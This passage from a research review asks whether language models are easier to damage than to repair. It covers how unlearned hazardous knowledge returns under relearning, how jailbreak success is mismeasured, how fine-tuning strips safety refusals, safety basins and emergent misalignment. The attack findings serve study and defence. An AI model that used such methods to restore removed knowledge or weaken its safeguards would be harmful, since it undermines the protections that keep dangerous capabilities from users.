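| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

The first four methods lost nearly all their effect. The fifth and sixth are hard to compare because their models had different accuracy after unlearning, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions that were almost equal at that point. On cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. On biology, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 29.6% without MCU, while with MCU it rose from 22.8% to 25.4%, which is about what guessing would give.

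The held-out fifth of each set contains only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so these gains amount to between two and three questions in one set and about one in the other. Similar gains on two other models make chance a less likely explanation. MCU also needed more than twice as many unlearning steps on cybersecurity to reach the matched level.

The last row complicates the explanation. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Xiao and colleagues describe its benefits as limited, but when they added it to the same base, it did better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions. MCU did better on biology and on the years of events. Avoiding dominant components is therefore probably not the only way to make unlearning last longer.

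### When nothing comes back

A model that recovers little in a relearning test may have truly lost the knowledge, may never have lost it, or may be too damaged to answer anything. Ataee and Triantafillou separated these cases by giving 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same amount of relearning. They also measured how much unlearning had changed the sensitivity of the weights to the forget set, to related material that the model should keep, and to general text.

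| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Models treated with RMU regained 27.4 points, and those treated with Adaptive-RMU, a variant of it, regained 30.2. If the collapsed models were guessing at about 25%, the reported losses imply that relearning restored nearly everything these two methods had removed. The models in the first row are a partial control because they still had their knowledge, and the same relearning added almost nothing. It is therefore unlikely that the large gains in the second row came from teaching the models the knowledge from scratch.

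Gradient ascent wrecked the model, yet it would rank among the most durable methods if judged only by the amount regained. A large internal change did not indicate lasting removal either. Across the 11 models, those whose sensitivity to the forget set changed more also tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65), perhaps because they had more to regain.

A relearning test can also miss knowledge that another test finds. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned a class of pictures. Brief fine-tuning on a few examples mostly failed to bring the class back. But inside the network, pictures of the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster, and a method that used this cluster restored recognition from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. Because the method builds on a standard way of teaching a classifier new classes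 from a few pictures, this result, like any relearning result, needs a comparison with a network that never saw the class.

The newest methods make forgetting more stable, but not necessarily permanent. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) addresses the tendency of gradient ascent to diverge. Its loss raises the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token to a set level, then stops raising it. Between forgetting steps, the method repairs damage to the model's performance on the retain set. On the Harry Potter books, it eliminated word-for-word recall and achieved a combined score of 0.818, against 0.753 for the next best method. On news articles, it stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning, while the strongest competitor collapsed.

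BLADE trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because switching off the added weights restores the original model if something goes wrong. It also means that the original weights still contain all the forgotten knowledge. A developer could merge the added weights into the original ones before releasing the model, but scores based on the model's answers can't show whether merging would remove the knowledge or only the ability to switch off the added weights.

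### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

Relearning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models with publicly available weights, argues for filtering pretraining data to build safeguards that resist tampering. Someone who wants the missing knowledge then has to teach it from the beginning, without the help that damaged networks get from their old weights. However, the developer has to decide before training what to exclude. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining for an existing large model.

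Distillation offers a way to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first suppressed an ability with gradient difference, RMU or a method that maximises uncertainty, then trained a second network, starting from random weights, to imitate the first network's outputs. The second network never receives the first one's weights, so it should not acquire knowledge that the first one's outputs hide completely. The paper compared relearning in the suppressed network, its distilled copy and a network trained on filtered data, which it treated as the gold standard. It concluded that distillation makes unlearning more robust.

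The distilled networks trained on the same data and for the same number of steps as the original ones, so this robustness took as many training steps as starting again. Distillation may still help a developer who can suppress an ability but cannot find every document that teaches it.

A third approach decides during training where the knowledge will go. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets aside some of the weights as removable and treats the two kinds of text differently:

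1. On forget text, training updates only the removable weights.
2. On retain text, the removable weights are zero while the network runs, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero permanently.

The last step is an ordinary zero ablation. It should cause little collateral damage because the network has already trained without those weights, and it should remove the knowledge because the forget text updated only those weights. Someone must therefore label the forget text before training.

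The same rule works much less well on a finished model, because the knowledge is already spread through the weights that will stay. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel blocks called experts. The researchers added removable experts and trained them on hazardous text while shielding the original weights from it. After they deleted the new experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP.

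The researchers added two mechanisms to move that knowledge. One keeps general text away from the removable experts, and the other steers hazardous text towards them. Together they left the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge behind, but either alone made little difference, with scores of 65.9% and 70.2%.

Anyone who removes knowledge from a finished model faces the same difficulty of finding where it is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) tests whether unlearning methods target the right place. It trained the details of invented people into chosen weights of existing language models, so the location of that information is known. It can then check whether an unlearning method changes those weights or only blocks the answers by changing other weights.

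## How much of the asymmetry comes from the way it is measured?

Measurement choices can make breaking a network look easier than repairing it even when the two are equally easy, and they can also do the opposite. Each experiment has its own mix of measurement faults, so no single figure can describe how much of the asymmetry they account for. But some of these faults shift results by as much as the asymmetries researchers have reported.

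### Any loss counts as damage, only a full return as repair

Suppose one edit is meant to stop a model from refusing, and another is meant to make it refuse. On 100 prompts the model used to refuse, the first edit produces 40 useful answers, 40 pieces of garbled text and 20 refusals. On 100 prompts the model used to answer, the second produces 40 coherent refusals, 40 pieces of garbled text and 20 answers. Both edits produce the intended behavior 40% of the time. But if damage counts whenever a refusal disappears, and repair counts only when a coherent refusal appears, damage scores 80% and repair 40%.

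Attack scores show how large this effect can be. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small models, with 50 harmful requests each. One measure counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The other required a language model to judge the reply specific and convincing. The average success rate was 68.3% by the first measure and 26.8% by the second. For attacks that translate the request into another language, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%. In one model, 31 of the 50 final replies to these attacks only translated the request back into English.

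The stricter measure did not always give the lower score. Under it, one attack's success rate on one model rose from 92% to 100%, presumably because a useful answer can contain a phrase from the refusal list. Automated judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on replies that contained no outright refusals. About 35% of the replies that one widely used judge counted as successful attacks were failures according to the human labels.

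Even a specific and convincing answer may be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) used web searches to check each step of an answer, and also checked whether the steps came in a workable order. These checks reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as failures on three of four benchmarks, and none on the fourth. The stricter criterion is not always better, though. Wu and colleagues note that a model should refuse some requests whatever the quality of its answer, so any other reply is a failure of the safeguard.

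A lenient criterion can also make repair look more successful than it is. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports harmful help and refusal separately, because reducing harmful help does not necessarily restore refusal. In the example above, counting a repair as successful whenever the harmful answer disappears would raise its score from 40% to 80%.

### Saturation and recovery above 100%

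The choice of scale can also change which of two edits appears to have the larger effect. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and d is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^−d).

| Edit | Score difference | Probability of the right answer | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | +6 to +2 | 99.8% to 88.1% | Still right |
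| Repairing | −1 to +1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | Wrong to right |

The damage is twice as large as the repair when measured by score difference, but the repair is about four times as large as the damage when measured by probability. Only the repair changed the model's top choice. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the score difference most.

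The logarithm of the right answer's probability, another common measure, can make damage look larger than repair because it can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. If two answers start out equally likely, lowering the log-odds of the right one by 6 reduces its log probability by 5.3, while raising them by 6 increases it by only 0.7. This difference disappears if the repair starts where the damage ended, because raising the log-odds by 6 then recovers the full 5.3.

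Measuring probability can also miss components that do harm, because a probability already near zero has little room to fall. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for two heads known to push towards the wrong name in the Mary and John task. With one kind of corrupted prompt, they detected only one of the heads using probability, but both using score difference.

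Researchers often report a repair as a share of what the corruption took away. Zhang and Nanda use this formula, in which each term is the score difference in that run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference between the two answers' scores is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that wrecks the network, so that both answers get the same score, brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, quote another formula from earlier work, which divides the patched difference by the clean one and gives 0% for the same patch.

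A patch that reached +6 would have a recovery of 125%. This can happen when an edit restores the helpful components but leaves out those that push towards the wrong answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested small circuits of GPT-2 small by replacing the activity in the rest of the network. On the Mary and John task, one type of circuit scored 149% on a similar scale when the replacements were average values, but 100% and 97% with two other kinds of replacement. A score of 149% departs from the original network about as far as a score of 51% would, so it does not mean that the circuit is better than complete.

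### Many attempts against one

If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose an experimenter tries 90 damaging edits on each case and keeps the best, but tries only one repair. If every edit in either direction has a 1% chance of working, damage will succeed in about 60% of cases and repair in 1%. In the aphasia study, the search for damage was also much more extensive than the search for a repair.

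Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition alone. When they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B once each, without any jailbreak, none succeeded by any of their measures. When they sent the same requests to the same model 100 times each, every request got at least one reply without refusal wording, and half got at least one that the stricter judge counted as a success. An informal reading of the replies put that last share at about 42%.

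The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. On another model, one method beat the other by 64% to 32%, but it lost by 16% to 66% after Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies per request. The first method also went from five separate searches to one, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Someone attacking a deployed model can keep trying, so allowing many attempts may be the right way to test a safeguard. But an advantage that comes from the number of attempts is not evidence that networks are inherently easier to break than to repair. An experiment on the network itself should allow the same number of candidate edits for breaking it as for repairing it. It should also choose the best edit on one set of cases and measure it on another, because part of the winning edit's score in a large search is usually due to luck.

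### Known answers and unknown ones

Experimenters usually test damage on questions the model answers correctly, and repair on questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has the knowledge to answer only 10 of the other 40. An edit that breaks half of the right answers and fixes half of the fixable ones will break 30 of 60 and fix 5 of 40, so the break rate is 50% and the fix rate is 12.5%. If only the 10 fixable questions were counted, the fix rate would also be 50%.

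Another mismatch arises when researchers look for the important components mainly on prompts the model gets right. On the Mary and John task, with average values as replacements, the circuits that Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. An edit guided by such a circuit could easily break right answers but miss the cause of the wrong ones. Adding 63 missing combinations of attention head and token position to a hand-built circuit raised its agreement with the full model on wrong answers from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered its agreement on right answers by 0.41 percentage points.

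Wrong answers may also beat the alternatives by smaller margins than right answers do, which would make them easier to disturb. For one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, on difficult science questions, agreement was 80.0% on right answers and 54.9% on errors. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared only cases with similar margins, agreement on right answers dropped to 46.7%, so the gap reversed. On the Mary and John task, however, a gap remained for every circuit and every kind of replacement after matching. A fair comparison therefore has to match margins, but differences in margin do not explain the whole asymmetry.

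### When longer answers looked like a repair

*An Emergent Mirage* describes a repair that looked much easier and more lasting than it was. The researchers had 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also ran the cycle starting with the safe ones. To test the model, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the replies. Training on the risky answers made the model misaligned, but about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment. It then stayed low even when they trained the model on the risky answers again.

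The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the near-instant repair largely disappeared, and a repaired model could become misaligned again. The difference in length had made the repair look faster and more permanent. The paper does not establish why length had this effect, and the experiment used only one model.

The scoring rule in that study could also make a loss of coherence look like a repair. A reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are misaligned, and further training makes three quarters of all replies incoherent at random. The count falls to 5, which looks like a 75% repair. Reporting the share of incoherent replies separately would show that coherence had fallen.

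### Damage that a single score misses

A repair can also reach its target but harm the model elsewhere. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of making two Gemma-2 models express a chosen concept, including steering, prompting and fine-tuning. Eleven of its 15 measures cover side effects, such as changes in fluency, mathematical ability, social bias, answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. The baseline for each result is the same model at zero steering strength.

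A common summary score combines how strongly a reply expresses the concept with how relevant and fluent the reply is. A steering method called A-PSR beat prompting on this score, but in the larger model it worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

Measuring only the target concept would also have missed a problem with prompts in other languages. In the smaller model, a simple steering vector raised the expression of the concept by 0.31 points out of 2, both in English and on average across four other languages. But fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and by 0.58 in the others.

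An average over many measures can also hide damage. If one of the eleven side-effect measures fell by its whole range and the other ten stayed the same, the average loss would be only 9%. Side effects can also be beneficial. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved the other measures. A comparison of damage and repair should therefore report each measure separately and apply the same measures to both, because repair will look harder if only the repair has to avoid side effects.

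### A standard for reporting both directions

Four requirements would remove many of these faults:

1. Sort the cases into right and wrong once, using the unedited model, and keep those groups for every test. Report the break rate on the first group and the fix rate on the second, along with the number of cases in each, because the same two rates can raise or lower accuracy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, follow part of this rule. Besides the share of all answers that an edit changes, they report how often initially right answers survive it.
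2. Run a random edit of equal size. Jin and colleagues replaced the internal vectors that one model used for reasoning. Replacing them with zeros changed 36.9% of its answers, but random noise of the same length as the original vectors changed only 1.4%.
3. Rerun the model without an edit, using the same sampling settings and number of attempts. Otherwise, ordinary variation between samples will look like an effect of the edit.
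4. Use equally strict endpoints. For refusals, this means sorting every output into coherent refusal, useful answer or neither, and requiring one of the first two for success in either direction.

The table shows how such a report might look for an invented model that starts with 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Run | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, new sample | 10 of 200 | 8 of 100 |
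| Random edit of equal size | 16 of 200 | 12 of 100 |
| Damaging edit | 60 of 200 | 9 of 100 |
| Repairing edit | 24 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

The damaging edit broke 60 answers, or 30% of those that were right, and the repairing edit fixed 34, or 34% of those that were wrong. Damage therefore looks nearly twice as easy by count, but not by rate. The random edit broke 8% and fixed 12%, so each deliberate edit's rate was 22 percentage points higher than the random edit's. The repairing edit also broke 24 right answers, eight more than the random edit did.

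## Does the geometry of networks favour breaking over repair?

Breaking a network could be easier than repairing it because there are far more ways to fail than to work. This argument applies to random edits, but fine-tuning and most steering are not random, and trained networks tolerate more random change than the argument suggests. Training also seems to move a model back towards behaviour it learned from more data, which can either damage or repair the model.

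### The volume argument

Picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Suppose that a fraction f of the points in some region work. Suppose also that an edit is blind, meaning that it is as likely to move the network from point X to point Y as from Y to X. Averaged over the region, moves out of the working points must then balance moves into them:

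f × chance that a working network breaks = (1 − f) × chance that a broken network recovers

If one point in a thousand works, a working network is 999 times as likely to break as a broken one is to recover. When the moves are so large that the starting point doesn't matter, this is the same as the blind redraw from the steering experiments, where f is the probability that a new answer is right.

The ratio depends on two conditions that repair experiments rarely meet. First, the edit's direction must be chosen blindly, whereas training and most steering use data to choose it. Second, the broken network must come from anywhere in the region, and most such networks are far from any that works. A network that someone has just damaged is close to a working one, and reversing the damage takes an edit of exactly the same length as the one that caused it.

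The ratio also doesn't indicate how likely either event is. If the working points form one wide region, most small moves from inside it stay inside, so blind damage is rare too.

### What a random push can do

In a model such as OLMo-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 in that space add up to 1, so each averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the vector's cosine with a fixed direction, such as the refusal direction, is the square root of that, or 1/64.

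A random push therefore has to be about 64 times as long as a deliberate one to move the activation equally far along that direction, and half the time it goes the wrong way. This hinders damage and repair equally. It helps explain why random directions had so little effect in some steering experiments, such as the one on minus signs.

A typical random push moves the activation about 64 units sideways for every unit it moves in the right direction. If any loss of the behaviour counts as a break, this sideways movement can only help to cause one, whereas a repair has to work despite it.

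Reversing unknown damage with random pushes is harder still. If the damage moved the activation a distance D, a random push of length s brings it closer to its old position only if the cosine between the push and the direction back is above s/(2D). For a push of length D/32, that threshold is 1/64, which about one random push in six exceeds. For a push as long as the damage, the threshold is 1/2, and practically no random push reaches it. But a repair doesn't have to restore the old activation if other states also work.

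### Stable regions in activation space

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how much change a network tolerates on the way from one activation to another. They used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its activation after the first layer, at the last token, with a mixture:

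mixture = A + α(B − A)

Here A and B are the activations from the two prompts, and α runs from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first as α increased, then jumped sharply and levelled off. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. In untrained models, the output changed almost evenly along the path, so training creates the tolerance.

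Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. They did not measure the size of the stable regions directly. In one model, the jump came around the middle of the path when they made the swap at a later layer.

A boundary in the middle favours neither direction, because leaving A takes as large a push as returning from B. If the jump came at α = 0.3 in both prompts, leaving A would take 30% of the distance and returning from B would take 70%. A jump at 0.7 would reverse those figures. Khemais found the same dependence on margins in a simple sum of carriers. The experiment covers only paths between two real activations, so it can't show what share of the whole space works.

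### The safety basin in weight space

Networks similarly tolerate small random changes to their weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four chat models in random directions, scaling each change to the length of the layer's weight vector, and tested the models' responses to 80 harmful requests. Each model stayed about as safe as before up to some distance, beyond which its safety collapsed abruptly. They call the region within that distance a safety basin and report that it was wider in a larger model.

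The only threshold the paper gives for all the models is half the length of the weights, beyond which the models were "completely broken". Its measure counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it can't distinguish lost refusals from garbled text. But the paper also reports that models still wrote fluently when attack success was high, so garbled text can't explain the whole collapse.

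Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples broke the same safeguards, raising attack success on Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.2% to 85.2%. The volume argument can't explain this, because it concerns random changes, and the model withstood many of those. Training can move a model out of the basin in a direction that random changes rarely take. It can also keep a model in the basin. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on a mix of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, attack success stayed at 0.2%.

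In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that the basin is wide in one direction and narrow in others. The wide direction, which they call the alignment direction, is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its counterpart without safety training. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while a small move in a harmful direction destroyed it. They conclude that the danger comes from movement at right angles to the alignment direction.

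That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the basin. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, yet models tolerate random changes well, so relatively few of those directions must be harmful. Yang and colleagues also report that harmful updates were closer to a right angle (average cosine 0.0006) than random ones were (0.0085). But Peng and colleagues' formula for two random directions, √(2/(πn)), gives a cosine of about 0.00001 for the model's seven billion weights. The reported random baseline is some 900 times larger than this, which makes the comparison difficult to interpret.

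Researchers disagree about whether other abilities have basins too. Peng and colleagues found that scores on three subjects from a general-knowledge test declined gradually as the random change grew, but *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports basins for every ability it tested. Performance stayed nearly constant inside them, and the models rapidly lost all abilities outside. By that account, pretraining creates a basin for basic language ability, and later training creates others near it. The safety basin was as large as the basic one in Llama and Qwen but much smaller in Mistral.

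A repaired model is not necessarily more fragile than one that was never damaged. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) restored the safety of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it. Attack success was almost zero, and it rose more slowly under random weight changes than in models treated with the two rival safety methods, so the repair had put the model in a broad basin rather than a narrow one.

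### Random changes that help

Random changes sometimes improve a network, which should almost never happen if working states are rare and isolated. Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to the weights of Llama-2 and Vicuna made jailbreak prompts much less effective. The prompts came from methods that had searched for jailbreaks that worked on those particular models. In this case the attack's success was fragile, and disturbing the weights acted as a repair. However, the Llama-2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model.

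Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for improvements more systematically. They made 1,000 small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and counted how many raised accuracy on a task by a given margin. The share grew steadily with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most of the improved versions did worse on other tasks. In a toy experiment, an untrained network had no useful weight settings nearby, while a network trained on several kinds of signal had many.

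They then tried thousands of random versions of a model, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them, which worked about as well as standard training methods. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and also achieved them without changing the weights, by giving each version a fixed random bias towards some words and against others. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes.

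The voting results are therefore weak evidence that better networks lie close by. But Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that possibility, and the share of single changes that help is a separate measurement. That share is hard to interpret, because a change that randomly makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right will raise the score at least slightly about half the time. Gan and Isola also attribute part of the gains to better formatting. They started from working models, so their results don't show how often a random change would repair a damaged one.

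Training does not have to search this space at random, and the change it needs can be simple. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) added one learned vector to each layer of a model, the same for every input and token. This raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching LoRA with about a hundredth as many trainable parameters. They infer that the models already had most of the ability and only needed help using it.

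When LoRA taught the model something arbitrary, such as a letter cipher or a lookup table, the part of its change that was the same for every input kept only 74% of the gain. That part kept 92% of the gain for rules the model could already follow, such as copying the input. So the path to a working state may be short when the network still has the ability and longer when the ability is missing. The length of that path matters much more than how rare working states are in the space as a whole.

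### Elasticity

The volume argument leaves out training history, which may make some working states easier to reach than others. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than later training. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats training as compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training reduces the total number of bits, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity between datasets.

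Let D₁ be a large dataset, such as the pretraining text, and D₂ a much smaller one, such as the safety examples. A third dataset, D₃, is smaller still and represents later fine-tuning. The theorem concerns how the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows:

change for D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × change for D₁

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the same disturbance affects the fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

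The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. It also assumes that the datasets are unrelated, that the probabilities of their texts all follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, and that D₁ is vastly larger than D₂ and D₂ vastly larger than D₃.

The direction of the change is also less certain than its size. The paper measures compression as a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean a shorter code and a better fit, but it interprets the increase in the theorem as a loss. The case that fine-tuning harms the safety data more therefore depends on the experiments.

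Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than to move it to a later one. They fine-tuned three models on three datasets, saving each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. The training loss was lower for going back in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss may also have been lower only because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

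Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples lost the positive behaviour faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

As a control, Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, and the models rebounded in the same way. Elasticity therefore pulls a model towards whichever behaviour it was trained on with more data, not towards failure in general. Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their rebound force, which comes from the model's current behaviour rather than the size of past datasets.

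Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) connected elasticity to the safety basin in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each would change the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the examples with the largest effect raised attack success from 2.1% to 18.4%, and those with a moderate effect raised it to 5.8%. The examples with the largest effect also left a narrower basin and moved the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model.

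The evidence that the weights themselves moved back towards their pretrained values is modest. In the last layer, examples with a larger effect pointed more towards the pretrained weights, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but the middle layers showed no such pattern. Many of the harmful examples were questions with very short answers, unlike the model's usual long replies, so some of the apparent return to pretraining may be a change of format.

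### Does elasticity fit both refusals and unlearning?

Elasticity can explain why developers struggle both to keep refusals in a model and to remove knowledge from it, although these seem like opposite problems. In both cases, the pretraining text influences the model more than later training does.

| Observation | Behaviour with more data behind it | Does elasticity fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals | Answering, from pretraining | Yes |
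| Unlearned facts return | Knowing the facts, from pretraining | Yes |
| Ordinary chat halves emergent misalignment | Normal behaviour, from all earlier training | Yes |
| One to ten examples restore refusals | Depends on which datasets one compares | Unclear |

The last row is the main difficulty for the theory. Safety training used more data than the harmful fine-tuning that followed, so one could say that refusals rebounded. But pretraining used far more data than either, and it should have pulled the model away from refusing. The theory can predict either outcome depending on which dataset one chooses, so it doesn't explain why refusals were so easy to restore.

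Elasticity is one possible explanation for the return of knowledge, but shared weights are another. They produce the same effect in a single linear unit, without any difference in the amount of data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model on two sets of similar facts, with many more examples of one set than the other, then unlearn both equally and compare how quickly they return. Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This is some evidence for elasticity, but those facts differed in more than the amount of data.

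### Path dependence

Restoring a training setting to its old value may not restore the model to its earlier state. Pollanen (2026) tested this in *The Viscosity of Logic* using direct preference optimisation (DPO), where a setting called β controls how the method weighs the preferences in its training pairs. Some copies of Mistral-7B trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, while others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01.

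Both groups finished at the same setting, but the models that took the detour were worse at logic. Their average score, which is positive when a model prefers the right answer, was −0.12, compared with +0.29 for the direct route. With five random seeds per route, a paired t-test gave p = 0.032. A rank-based test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

The detour also took twice as many training steps, and the paper reports no run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra training alone could have caused the loss. The logic score came from only three test items, and scores varied widely between seeds. For resistance to false claims, one run of the direct route scored +1.25, while the average of the five seeds was −0.75.

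If the result holds, reversing a procedure does not always reverse its effect. The five rounds of misalignment and realignment by Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest the same. But path dependence does not inherently favour damage, because a good behaviour can also outlast the training that produced it. Huang and colleagues found that earlier training made a lost behaviour quicker to relearn, whether it was good or bad.

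### Broad and narrow solutions

Geometry may favour broad failures over narrow ones. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad medical advice becomes misaligned beyond medicine, though it could in principle have become bad only at medicine. According to Epifano's summary of work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), the narrow solution exists, but models learn it only with an added penalty on how far their outputs drift. The broad solution is more stable and more efficient.

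This may explain why a small amount of bad data does so much damage, since the model learns a general change in character instead of an exception for one subject. But the comparison is between broad and narrow failure, not between failure and success. Repair can spread just as broadly. For example, correct health advice repaired a model trained on insecure code. If broad solutions are easier to learn in general, that makes both damage and repair easier.

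### Which results geometry explains

The volume argument best fits experiments with blind edits. Random weight changes with a norm more than half that of the weights destroy a model, and nobody would expect a second random change of that size to restore it. The argument may also explain why restoring one attention head in a damaged network often produced garbage output, since mixtures of healthy and damaged activations far outnumber the states the network has learned to handle.

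The volume argument explains much less about deliberate edits, because the training data determines the direction of the change, whether the edit removes refusals or restores them. It also doesn't explain why steering breaks correct answers, which is largely due to base rates and missing information. It makes the wrong prediction for unlearning, since the state that someone worked to create is the one that is lost. Elasticity and shared weights both predict that the old knowledge will return, but neither implies that networks are generally easier to break than to repair.

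## Does the asymmetry limit safety methods that rely on repair?

Even if networks have no built-in bias towards failure, someone repairing a model may be at a disadvantage for other reasons. They may not know what the right behaviour is, they may have to guarantee it on every input, and someone else may change the model afterwards. Each of these problems limits some repairs but not all.

### What a repair has to know

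Suppose a question has k possible answers. Someone who wants to break a right answer can switch to any other option without knowing anything about the question. Someone who wants to correct a wrong answer has to find the right one among the k − 1 that remain. If those are equally likely, this takes:

information needed = log₂(k − 1) bits

With two options, choosing the right replacement for a wrong answer takes zero bits of information, so flipping a wrong minus sign always corrects it. The choice takes about 1.6 bits with four options and about 10 bits with 1,000 possible names. The repairer also has to know that the answer is wrong.

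The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, rules out one source for those bits. Let X be the right answer, Y the damaged network and Z the network after the repair. If the repairer works from Y alone, then:

information about X in Z ≤ information about X in Y

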